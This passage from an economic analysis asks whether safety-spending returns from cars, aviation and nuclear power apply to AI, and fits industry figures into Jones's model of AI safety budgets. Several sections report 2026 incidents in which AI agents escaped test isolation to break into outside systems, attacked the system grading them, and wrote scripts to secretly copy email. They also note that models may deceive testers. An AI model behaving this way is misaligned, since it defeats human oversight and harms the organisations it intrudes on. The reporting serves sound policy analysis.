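The result fails if the percentage rises with spending. Suppose a firm can stop breaches only by a complete redesign costing $4.5 million, and anything cheaper does nothing. If its expected loss is $5 million, it should buy the redesign, spending 90 percent of that loss. The result also fails for the two banks, because guards at one remove 16 percent of the town's robberies and guards at the other remove 76 percent of the rest. At $60,000 per robbery, the town's expected loss is $3 million, and it does best by spending $2 million on guards at both. Spending only the first million would leave it $520,000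 worse off than spending nothing.

The model also assumes that a firm's chance of a breach depends only on its own spending. A firm that drives attackers to its neighbour may spend too much from society's point of view, because it counts the whole benefit while the neighbour bears the loss. A firm whose hidden defences protect everyone, as Lojack does against car theft, may spend too little because others share the benefit. A firm that could not survive a large breach may reasonably spend more than 37 percent of its expected loss, because the model treats a small chance of ruin like any other expected loss.

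### Where returns fall and where they hold

Security spending keeps its returns best at points every attacker has to pass. After a hijacker parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in 1971, seventeen others demanded a ransom and a parachute, and none succeeded. All the jumps were from two types of aircraft, and manufacturers or airlines could stop them by changing the rear door so that it would not open in flight. Hijackers had to pass airport screening, but attackers who wanted hostages could find them elsewhere. A defence loses most of its value when attackers can see it and easily switch to another target or method.

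Returns also hold when a few people commit most attacks, because arresting them protects every target. If police arrested a fifth of the robbers in the invented town and nobody replaced them, robberies would fall from 50 to 40, and none would shift to other banks. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes such offensive measures from defensive ones, which make an attack more costly or less likely to succeed. Arrests achieve little if new attackers quickly replace those arrested, as they might where stealing is profitable.

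Attackers can also share what they learn, so a defence may weaken over time even if nobody changes target. NHTSA's follow-up studies found that seat belts and air bags stayed effective, but a bank's guards may not. If robbers learned enough about the guards at both banks to raise their success rate from 10 to 30 percent, the same $2 million a year would prevent 20 robberies instead of 40, and the cost per robbery prevented would rise from $50,000 to $100,000. Developers who build safeguards against the misuse of AI models face the same problem, and AI systems may themselves adapt to the measures meant to control them.

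## How AI differs from the three industries

A return on safety spending measured in road transport or aviation applies to AI only if AI shares the conditions that produced that return. Most people who compare AI with these industries don't test whether it does, because they want to copy rules and institutions, and that requires less similarity.

### What existing comparisons borrow

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and sorts them into four groups. Three groups cover the early nuclear age, military strategy and international agreements. The fourth covers domestic safety regulation, including proposals for outside inspectors, incident reporting, liability law and a duty on AI developers to show that risks stay below a set limit. The works rely on historical cases, comparisons between industries and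 strategic argument, which cannot be used to estimate how much risk falls per dollar spent on safety.

Hatz reasonably argues that the analogy is useful even where the two fields differ, because it provides concepts, helps identify policies that will fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But she adds that directly transferring a policy would require the fields to be closely similar, and transferring a numerical estimate must require this too.

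Stafford and colleagues (2022) modelled a technology race and found that investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Such offsetting behaviour was small or absent among drivers who wore seat belts, but companies racing each other may behave more like Formula One drivers.

In their Oxford study of voluntary programmes, Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude from regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories that industry consortia have been key to improving safety. Like the histories of CAST and INPO, this evidence can't isolate the consortia's own effect.

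*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares regulators' risk limits in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one. American aviation rules require the probability of a critical system failure to stay below one in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly set their own limits, which are loosely defined. A government could likewise require AI developers to prove their products are safe enough, but developers have no failure rates for parts from which to calculate a figure like one in a billion.

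*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear regulator already uses safety cases to judge plants. An AI developer could write one without a numerical accident rate, but a modeller could not learn from it what the next dollar of safety spending achieves.

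### Frequent small failures

The older industries have many small failures to study, from car crashes to unplanned reactor outages. Until recently, AI had few comparable failures.

That changed in 2026 with failures of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. In July, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them during security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*.

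OpenAI and Anthropic responded quickly to the rogue agent hacks. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, disclosed its involvement two days later and published its investigation on 26 August (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). Both companies also paused some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). By comparison, many governments have not completed the required reports on airline accidents.

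But an agent escaped again in September, after OpenAI's first round of fixes, and the company paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and then moved it offline, as Anthropic had already done, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*. The first fixes may still have prevented some escapes, but nobody has estimated how many.

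There are far more failures than these to study. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites Axios reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes. The number depends on how hard the companies look, so a rise wouldn't prove that the agents had become more dangerous.

AI lacks aviation's institutions for learning from mistakes and failures. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot recalls reporting his own mistake to NASA, which protected his identity and had no power to punish him. The Linux Foundation has proposed a shared exchange for findings about AI, mainly security incidents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, developers currently hold detailed records of their own failures, while outside researchers rely on public reports.

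Small failures also have to resemble large ones if fixing their causes is to prevent both. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits for days, but the company could still stop them. Fixing the causes of such incidents might prevent catastrophic ones. But a good record on small failures can be misleading, as it was for the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

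### Stable physics

Human bodies and the laws of motion don't change from one car model to the next, which is one reason seat belts still work about as well as when NHTSA first measured them. Swedish engineers could work out survivable speeds from crash forces. Reactors are more complicated, but engineers know how nuclear fuel heats up and what happens when cooling stops.

Nobody has comparable laws for the behaviour of AI models. Behrens and Özcan point out that developers often don't fully understand how their systems work, and that the systems can show abilities nobody anticipated. The effects of a safety measure can therefore be hard to predict. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was caused by training meant to help models resist prompt injections,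 which are instructions an attacker hides in text to hijack a model.

Some AI safety measures rest on stable engineering. A model running on a computer with no internet connection can't attack a website, however capable it is. Such measures resemble median barriers, which work whatever the driver intends, and they should stay effective longer than training a model to behave well. They still have to be built without gaps.

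### A countable measure of exposure

Vehicle-miles, boardings and reactor-years are imperfect measures of use, but researchers agree on how to count them. Trout and colleagues report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI usage grew about 4.5-fold annually. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent in two years. Airlines cut their death risk by 7 percent a year, so the same reduction took them more than twenty years.

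The comparison makes AI look better than it should, because the usage index combines messages and business spending with tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens for the same task and fails just as often, its failures per token fall by 90 percent, although the customer is no safer. Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy, and the period too short, for strong conclusions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, compiled the index and would presumably benefit if AI were easier to insure.

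Customer usage is also the wrong denominator for the July and September incidents, which happened inside OpenAI during testing and training. A better denominator might be the number of hours of agent activity, training runs or new model generations. The choice matters for the same reason that Gan's distinction between state and step hazard does.

### Bounded losses

A car crash kills a few people and an airliner crash a few hundred, so either industry can correct its mistakes afterwards. Reactor losses are far more uneven, with a few accidents accounting for most of the cost. The United States deals with this by capping private cover. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident's liability, the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

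Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that, and note that nobody can insure against extinction. The worst AI losses also seem to be growing. In 2022 a notable case involved an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but a loss of that size would far exceed private cover.

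AI failures can also be correlated in a way that car crashes are not, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a year. If failures are independent, about ten firms have one each year, and hardly ever more than 25. If all the firms use one model and only a flaw in that model can cause a failure, no firm has one in about 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 have one in the remaining year. The average is the same, but a researcher who studied the second case for a decade would probably see no failures, whatever the firms had spent on safety.

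### Time between design generations

Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing a technology, using it and learning from its use takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with about 10 years for cars, 45 for aircraft and 50 for nuclear plants. They argue that AI could therefore achieve the safety gains of older industries much sooner, but they don't predict that it will.

The older industries offer little evidence that shorter cycles mean faster learning. Death risk per airline boarding fell 39-fold in about half a century, or roughly one aircraft cycle. American car occupants' deaths per mile fell only fivefold over a similar period, or about five car cycles. Airlines improved this much within one cycle by retraining crews, changing procedures and fitting new equipment to existing aircraft.

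Short cycles can also make a result useless before anyone applies it. Suppose researchers need six months after a model's release to measure how well a safeguard works. If the next generation arrives after eight months, the result is current for only two months. The length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so it quadruples in those eight months, and the safeguard then has to work on a much more capable system. NHTSA could take years over a study because millions of cars with the same belts were still on the road when it finished.

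Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. Trout and colleagues accept that loss data will lose value within months, so they want insurers to rely on repeated tests of current systems.

AI systems accumulate use quickly and are replaced quickly, and whether this makes safety easier or harder to demonstrate depends mostly on how rare the failure is. By the rule used for reactors, showing that a chatbot fails less than once in a million conversations requires about 3 million conversations without a failure, which a service handling a million a day can collect in three days. Showing that a model causes fewer than one catastrophe per 10,000 years of operation would require 30,000 years without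 one. The developer will have replaced the model long before then, unless it runs a great many copies and each copy's operating time counts separately toward the total.

Some findings about organisations may stay valid for longer. Brundage and colleagues treat governance and safety culture as slower to change, and suggest examining them in periodic deep reviews. If peer inspection did make reactor operators more careful, that finding is more likely to still apply after several generations of AI models than the measured effect of a particular filter.

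### Hazards that do not adapt

Most safety gains in aviation, nuclear power and road transport came from preventing accidents, although aviation also faces hijackers. AI developers face people who try to misuse their models, and the models themselves work around obstacles. According to TechRadar, the models in the July incident kept looking for other routes when controls blocked them.

An agent need not be hostile to exploit gaps in its confinement. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. An agent that is good at finding ways to complete a task will also find these gaps, so closing one may achieve little while it can still use the others. The move to offline training closes many gaps at once. Its return could therefore be much higher than that of each earlier fix, and a modeller who extrapolated from the earlier fixes would miss this.

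Adaptation can also make safety measurements unreliable. According to Amodei, the July agents tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Behrens and Özcan warn that advanced models can deceive people during testing. A car does not recognize a crash test and behave better during it, so NHTSA never had to ask whether that explained a measured improvement.

### Benefits to whoever pays

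People who buy a car with air bags get most of the protection themselves. An airline that avoids crashes keeps its passengers and aircraft, and reactor owners share one another's losses through mutual insurance. In each industry, much of the benefit of safety goes to those who pay for it, which helps to explain why they spend so much.

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a reply to Jones, Chevalier argues that a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, whereas spending on safety in car and air travel or during the Covid-19 pandemic mainly protects the people or country that pays for it. Jones uses figures from those settings to value AI safety. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so a government that counts only American lives leaves out about 96 percent of the lives at stake.

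Asteroid defence has the same feature, so Chevalier asks what value of life American spending on it implies. She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid that could end civilisation at one in 700,000. The yearly chance of a smaller "city-killer" striking somewhere on Earth is one in 20,000, and 2 percent of those strikes would hit the United States. The combined yearly chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid or a city-killer hitting the United States is therefore 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that the American programme has halved this, which lowers the chance by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 lives saved for $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life. She compares this with a benchmark of $7.5 million that she takes from Jones.

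The result is sensitive to her assumptions, which she acknowledges are rough. She assumes that all Americans die even when the asteroid destroys only a city. Counting only the civilisation-ending asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million. But the asteroid that NASA deflected in its 2022 test was only big enough to destroy a city. If the programme halves only the risk from asteroids of that size, and such a strike kills a million Americans, the programme saves five lives in ten years at $600 million each. The calculation therefore can't establish that the United States undervalues protection against extinction.

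Her point about who pays is stronger. The American and European space agencies account for nearly all spending on asteroid defence. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing, although an asteroid could hit any of them. With AI, countries are also tempted not to hold back because they would give up income that their rivals could collect. If some countries speed up when others slow down, part of the safety gain is lost, as it is when families drive instead of flying.

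Low spending on preventing extinction may also mean that values of life borrowed from the three industries don't apply to extinction risk. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may be unable to judge very small probabilities. Outright opposition doesn't explain the low spending, since only 9 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

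### Which AI hazards resemble the older ones

These conditions don't apply equally to every AI risk. A deployment accident is a harmful mistake by a system in use, such as a coding agent deleting a company's database. Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with AI. The table compares both with loss of control.

| Condition | Deployment accidents | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
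| Frequent small failures | Yes | Yes, but many go undetected | Some since 2026 |
| Stable mechanism | Partly | Partly | Largely unknown |
| Countable exposure | Yes, through usage | Attempts are hard to count | No agreed unit |
| Bounded losses | Usually | Not for mass-casualty weapons | No |
| Results stay valid long enough to use | Often, if failures are common | Until attackers learn | Doubtful |
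| Hazard does not adapt | Mostly | No | Probably not |
| Payer gets the benefit | Largely | Partly | Very little |

The experience of the three industries is most likely to transfer to AI deployment accidents, because companies that sell or use AI pay for many of the errors, the errors are frequent, and insurers can pool the risk. Trout and colleagues offer anaesthesia as a precedent. American anaesthetists and malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims, used them to develop safer practices, and cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted these practices. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project probably deserves some of the credit, though equipment and training were changing too, and the comparison has no control group.

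Misuse of AI resembles the crimes and attacks that security researchers have studied for decades, so studies of metal detectors and car trackers are better guides to it than studies of seat belts. Still, Trout and colleagues expect insurers to struggle with criminal misuse, as they have with other cybercrime. If attackers could use AI to make biological weapons, the possible losses would also be far larger than in any of the security studies.

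Loss of control does not meet most of the conditions, but it has something in common with ordinary failures. According to OpenAI, the July agents were pursuing the task it had given them in ways it had not intended. Coding agents that delete databases do the same. Better isolation, monitoring and reporting for everyday accidents could therefore also reduce the risk of loss of control. The size of that reduction is unknown and could not be inferred from a fall in ordinary accidents.

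## Using the industry figures in a model of AI risk

A modeller who has no measured return for AI can see what the industry figures would imply by putting them into Jones's model. The model suits this because it calculates the best budget from a curve for how risk falls with spending.

### Jones's curve

In Jones's model, AI poses a single risk of extinction that comes due at the end of a period of about ten years. With the symbols slightly rearranged, the risk is

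risk = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−*kz*))

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and *z* is total spending over the period, measured in years of gross domestic product (GDP). The effectiveness *k* sets how fast the removable risk shrinks as spending rises. Jones expresses *k* through ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, so *k* = −ln(1 − ξ).

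In his baseline, the starting risk is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both 0.5. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk to 0.75 percent, spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5 percent.

In his simulations, Jones draws φ uniformly from 0 to 1 and ξ uniformly from 0 to 0.99, rather than deriving them from accident data. This gives *k* a range of 0 to about 4.6. He draws the starting risk uniformly from 0 to 2 percent. He acknowledges that these ranges reflect how little is known about the true values.

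At the baseline, Jones's formula gives an optimal budget of 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations, the average optimal budget is 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the published chapter, repeats in its abstract that spending at least 1 percent a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), drawing on an interview with Jones, reports results that match the draft, with an average slightly above 8 percent and zero in about a third of cases.

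### Ten years of costs

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. Jones values removing the whole 1 percent at about 1.2 years' GDP, so removing a third of it is worth about 0.4 years' GDP. By that valuation, the optimal budget costs almost four times as much as the risk reduction is worth.

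The mismatch seems to come from the units. The formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of the spending as if it lasted one year instead of ten. According to the economist Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the last dollar each person spends at any optimum should lower that person's risk by one divided by the value of a statistical life, or one in 10 million. At Jones's baseline, the last dollar buys only about ten cents' worth of safety.

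If the formula counts all ten years of cost, the best budget at the baseline is zero unless spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 80 percent of the removable risk. In Jones's version, the threshold is only 15 percent. By a rough calculation, counting all ten years would make the best budget zero in about four in five of his simulations. Spending more on AI safety could still be justified, but the case would depend much more on the starting risk and on how well the money works. The calculations below give both versions.

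### Putting car safety equipment into the curve

By NHTSA's estimates, safety devices prevented about 53 percent of the road deaths that would otherwise have occurred in 2019. If all road deaths are preventable in principle, e^(−*kz*) is 0.47 and *kz* is 0.75. Dividing 0.75 by the devices' cost in years of GDP gives *k*.

American GDP was about $21.4 trillion in 2019. Buyers and drivers paid $38 billion for the devices that year, or 0.18 percent of GDP, which gives a *k* of about 420. From 1968 to 2019 they paid $1.05 trillion, or 4.9 percent of 2019 GDP, which gives a *k* of about 15. The first value is 28 times the second because spending over the whole period was 28 times spending in 2019. Both values are far above 4.6, the top of Jones's range.

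The 2019 bill understates the cost of the devices that saved lives that year, because most of them were in older cars. The 52-year bill overstates it, because it includes equipment in cars scrapped decades ago.

In Jones's model, protection must also last a whole decade. A country that stopped buying safety equipment after one year would soon have unprotected cars again, so a modeller should count the 2019 cost ten times. That gives a *k* of about 42.

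| Source of the effectiveness figure | *k* | Best budget, Jones's formula | Best budget, all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, a year's GDP removes 20% of removable risk | 0.22 | 7.2% of GDP | 0 |
| Jones, a year's GDP removes 50% | 0.69 | 15.8% | 0 |
| Jones, a year's GDP removes 99% | 4.6 | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Car equipment, 52 years of cost | 15 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Car equipment, ten years at the 2019 cost | 42 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
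| Car equipment, 2019 cost alone | 420 | 0.19% | 0.13% |

All rows use Jones's baseline for everything except *k*.

The best budget first rises with effectiveness (*k*) and then falls. Spending isn't worth starting if it does very little, and a small budget removes nearly all of the removable risk if spending is highly effective. At a *k* of 15, for example, 1.4 percent of GDP a year removes about 89 percent of that risk. The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending has the same pattern because it uses the same curve. With Jones's formula, the best budget peaks at 15.9 percent of GDP, at a *k* of 0.63, so his baseline happens to be close to the peak. When all ten years of cost are counted, the peak is 2.2 percent, at a *k* of about 4.65.

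The optimal budget can therefore be low because safety spending is effective. Replacing Jones's baseline with the road figures lowers the recommended budget from 15.8 to 1.3 percent because each dollar reduces risk more, so the road figures are not evidence against spending.

None of the values of *k* from road safety is right for AI. The equipment's cost depends on the number of cars, so if Americans had been twice as rich but owned the same cars, *k* would have been twice as high even though the devices worked no better. There is no reason for the cost of making AI safe to have the same relation to national output as the cost of this equipment. The $38 billion also covers only fitting devices that engineers already understood, whereas much AI safety spending has to go towards finding out what works.

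The choice among the three road figures also depends on how long AI safety measures stay effective, which nobody knows. If a method for controlling one model also works on its successors, the spending gives lasting protection. If each generation needs new methods, the developer has to pay for them every eight months or so, and *k* could be far lower than the table's figures.

### How much the world spends on AI safety

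To use an elasticity from road policing, a modeller also needs to know how much the world spends on AI safety now.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists grant-makers' donations, which add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of each total. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, cites an older estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that global spending to reduce existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024.

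The $1.8 billion figure is weak evidence. The compilers describe many of their numbers as best guesses, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives to another. Longview Philanthropy's $350 million is double its figure for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. The funders may also not spend what they plan.

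The list's largest omissions are probably governments and the AI companies themselves. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Anthropic's compute bill was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Gan's scenario assumes that a lab devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety research. At that share, Anthropic would be spending about $0.9 billion a year on safety compute, half as much as all the listed funders together.

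If two or three companies spend on that scale, the world total is nearer $4 billion than $2 billion. Both sums are far below the minimum Jones recommends, which is 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion. The listed donations are about 0.006 percent of GDP.

### An elasticity from policing

The smaller estimate from Oregon's trooper layoffs is an elasticity of about 0.12. On Jones's curve, the elasticity equals *k* times total spending over the decade, measured as a share of one year's GDP. If the same elasticity applies to the removable part of AI risk at the listed spending of $1.8 billion a year, *k* is 0.12 ÷ 0.00058, or about 207. The best budget is then 0.35 percent of GDP a year by his formula, and 0.23 percent, or about $72 billion a year, when all ten years of cost are counted.

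The modeller could instead assume that the elasticity stays at 0.12 at every level of spending. Each doubling of spending then removes about 8 percent of the remaining removable risk, and the best budgets rise to 3.2 and 0.43 percent. The two curves have the same slope at $1.8 billion a year but are very different at budgets a hundred times larger, and there is no data from policing or AI for an increase of that size.

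The result depends on current spending, which is uncertain. If the world already spends $4 billion a year, the same elasticity implies a *k* of 93 instead of 207, because it took more money to produce the same response. With all ten years of cost counted, the best budget on Jones's curve nearly doubles, from 0.23 to 0.43 percent of GDP.

### Air marshals and cockpit doors

Using Landes's elasticity for hijackings in the curve requires a guess at the cost of catching hijackers. Stewart and Mueller's estimates for cockpit doors and air marshals already include spending.

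They estimate that the doors prevent 16.7 percent of the expected deaths for $40 million a year, and the marshals 1.67 percent for $900 million. American GDP was about $14.7 trillion at the time. Counting ten years of spending on each measure, as with the cars, gives these results.

| Source of the effectiveness figure | *k* | Best budget, Jones's formula | Best budget, all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
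| Air marshals | 27 | 1.9% of GDP | 1.0% |
| Oregon troopers, at $1.8 billion of AI safety spending | 207 | 0.35% | 0.23% |
| Cockpit doors | 6,700 | 0.016% | 0.012% |

A modeller who bases AI safety spending on air marshals would spend about 80 times as much as one who bases it on cockpit doors, although both measures protect the same aircraft against the same attack.

Even the doors can remove only part of the risk, and fitting a second set would not prevent another 16.7 percent of deaths. Jones's curve assumes that the first and last dollars reduce risk through the same process, so a *k* estimated from one cheap measure probably exaggerates what a larger programme would achieve.

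### Fitting the curve to forecasters instead

Gan uses judgments about AI in place of figures from other industries. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied a worked example in which a lab racing at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In this example, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, but it would be about 40 percent if third-party assessors limited each company's risk.

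Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and calculates how productive the research must be to lower the probability from 75 percent to 40 percent. These probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. The pause adds about 0.018 of hazard, so a year of research has to shrink the hazard after the pause to 0.493, or 36 percent of its original size. That requires each month of research to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

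Gan acknowledges that the number depends on the two forecasts. If the forecasters had expected the regime to lower the probability only to 60 percent, the same calculation would give 3.6 percent a month. This matters in Gan's model, where a regulator wants to cap monthly risk and keep any delay under a year. No rule can do both if productivity is less than 57 percent of the fitted value, and 3.6 percent a month is well below that threshold.

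Gan's fitted rate of 8.3 percent a month is optimistic compared with the airline record. The risk of dying on a flight fell by about 7 percent a year for half a century, with all causes of improvement included. At that pace, the 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent, instead of to 40 percent. AI research may well move faster than aviation, since labs can run many experiments in a day and AI systems do some of the work. But the forecasters' figure assumes that this is true of safety research, which nobody has shown.

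### Which parameters the industries inform

The industry figures are most useful for estimating φ, the removable share of risk. Safety devices prevented about half of potential road deaths, and the remaining risk of flying is a small fraction of what it was in the 1970s. A modeller could reasonably put more weight on values above 0.5 than Jones does, at least for everyday AI accidents. For loss of control, or for attackers who adapt, φ could still be close to zero. Jones uses one curve for both worst cases, which Gilson describes as a weapon in the wrong hands and an AI that wipes out humanity by itself, even though φ may differ greatly between them.

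A better estimate of φ hardly helps to set a budget if spending is as effective as car equipment. With a *k* of 42 and all ten years of cost, raising φ from 0.25 to 1 increases the best budget only from 0.6 to 0.9 percent of GDP. The remaining risk changes much more, falling from 0.75 percent to almost zero.

The industry figures give values of *k* from 15 to several thousand, all above Jones's. This is partly because researchers study measures that firms or governments thought worth buying. NHTSA's totals, for example, don't include failed approaches to car safety. The figures are therefore a reason to extend Jones's range upwards, but not to drop its lower end. They also support his assumption that returns eventually diminish, although when defences have gaps, returns can rise until someone closes the last one.

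The industry figures can't be used to estimate δ₀, the starting risk, or how many years remain before the danger arrives. When spending is not very effective, the best budget depends heavily on δ₀. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With his baseline effectiveness and all ten years of cost counted, raising δ₀ from 1 to 5 percent raises the best budget from zero to 8.3 percent of GDP a year. With a *k* of 42, the same change raises it only from about 0.8 to just over 1.1 percent.

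Lashkari questions whether safety spending is a separate choice, since most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast AI develops. If a pause or a limit on training lowers the risk, the main cost is the income and services that people forgo, which doesn't appear in any safety budget. The car figures include no such cost, because people kept driving while engineers improved the cars. The closest industry example is the 20-month grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, and no study has estimated how much it reduced risk per dollar lost.
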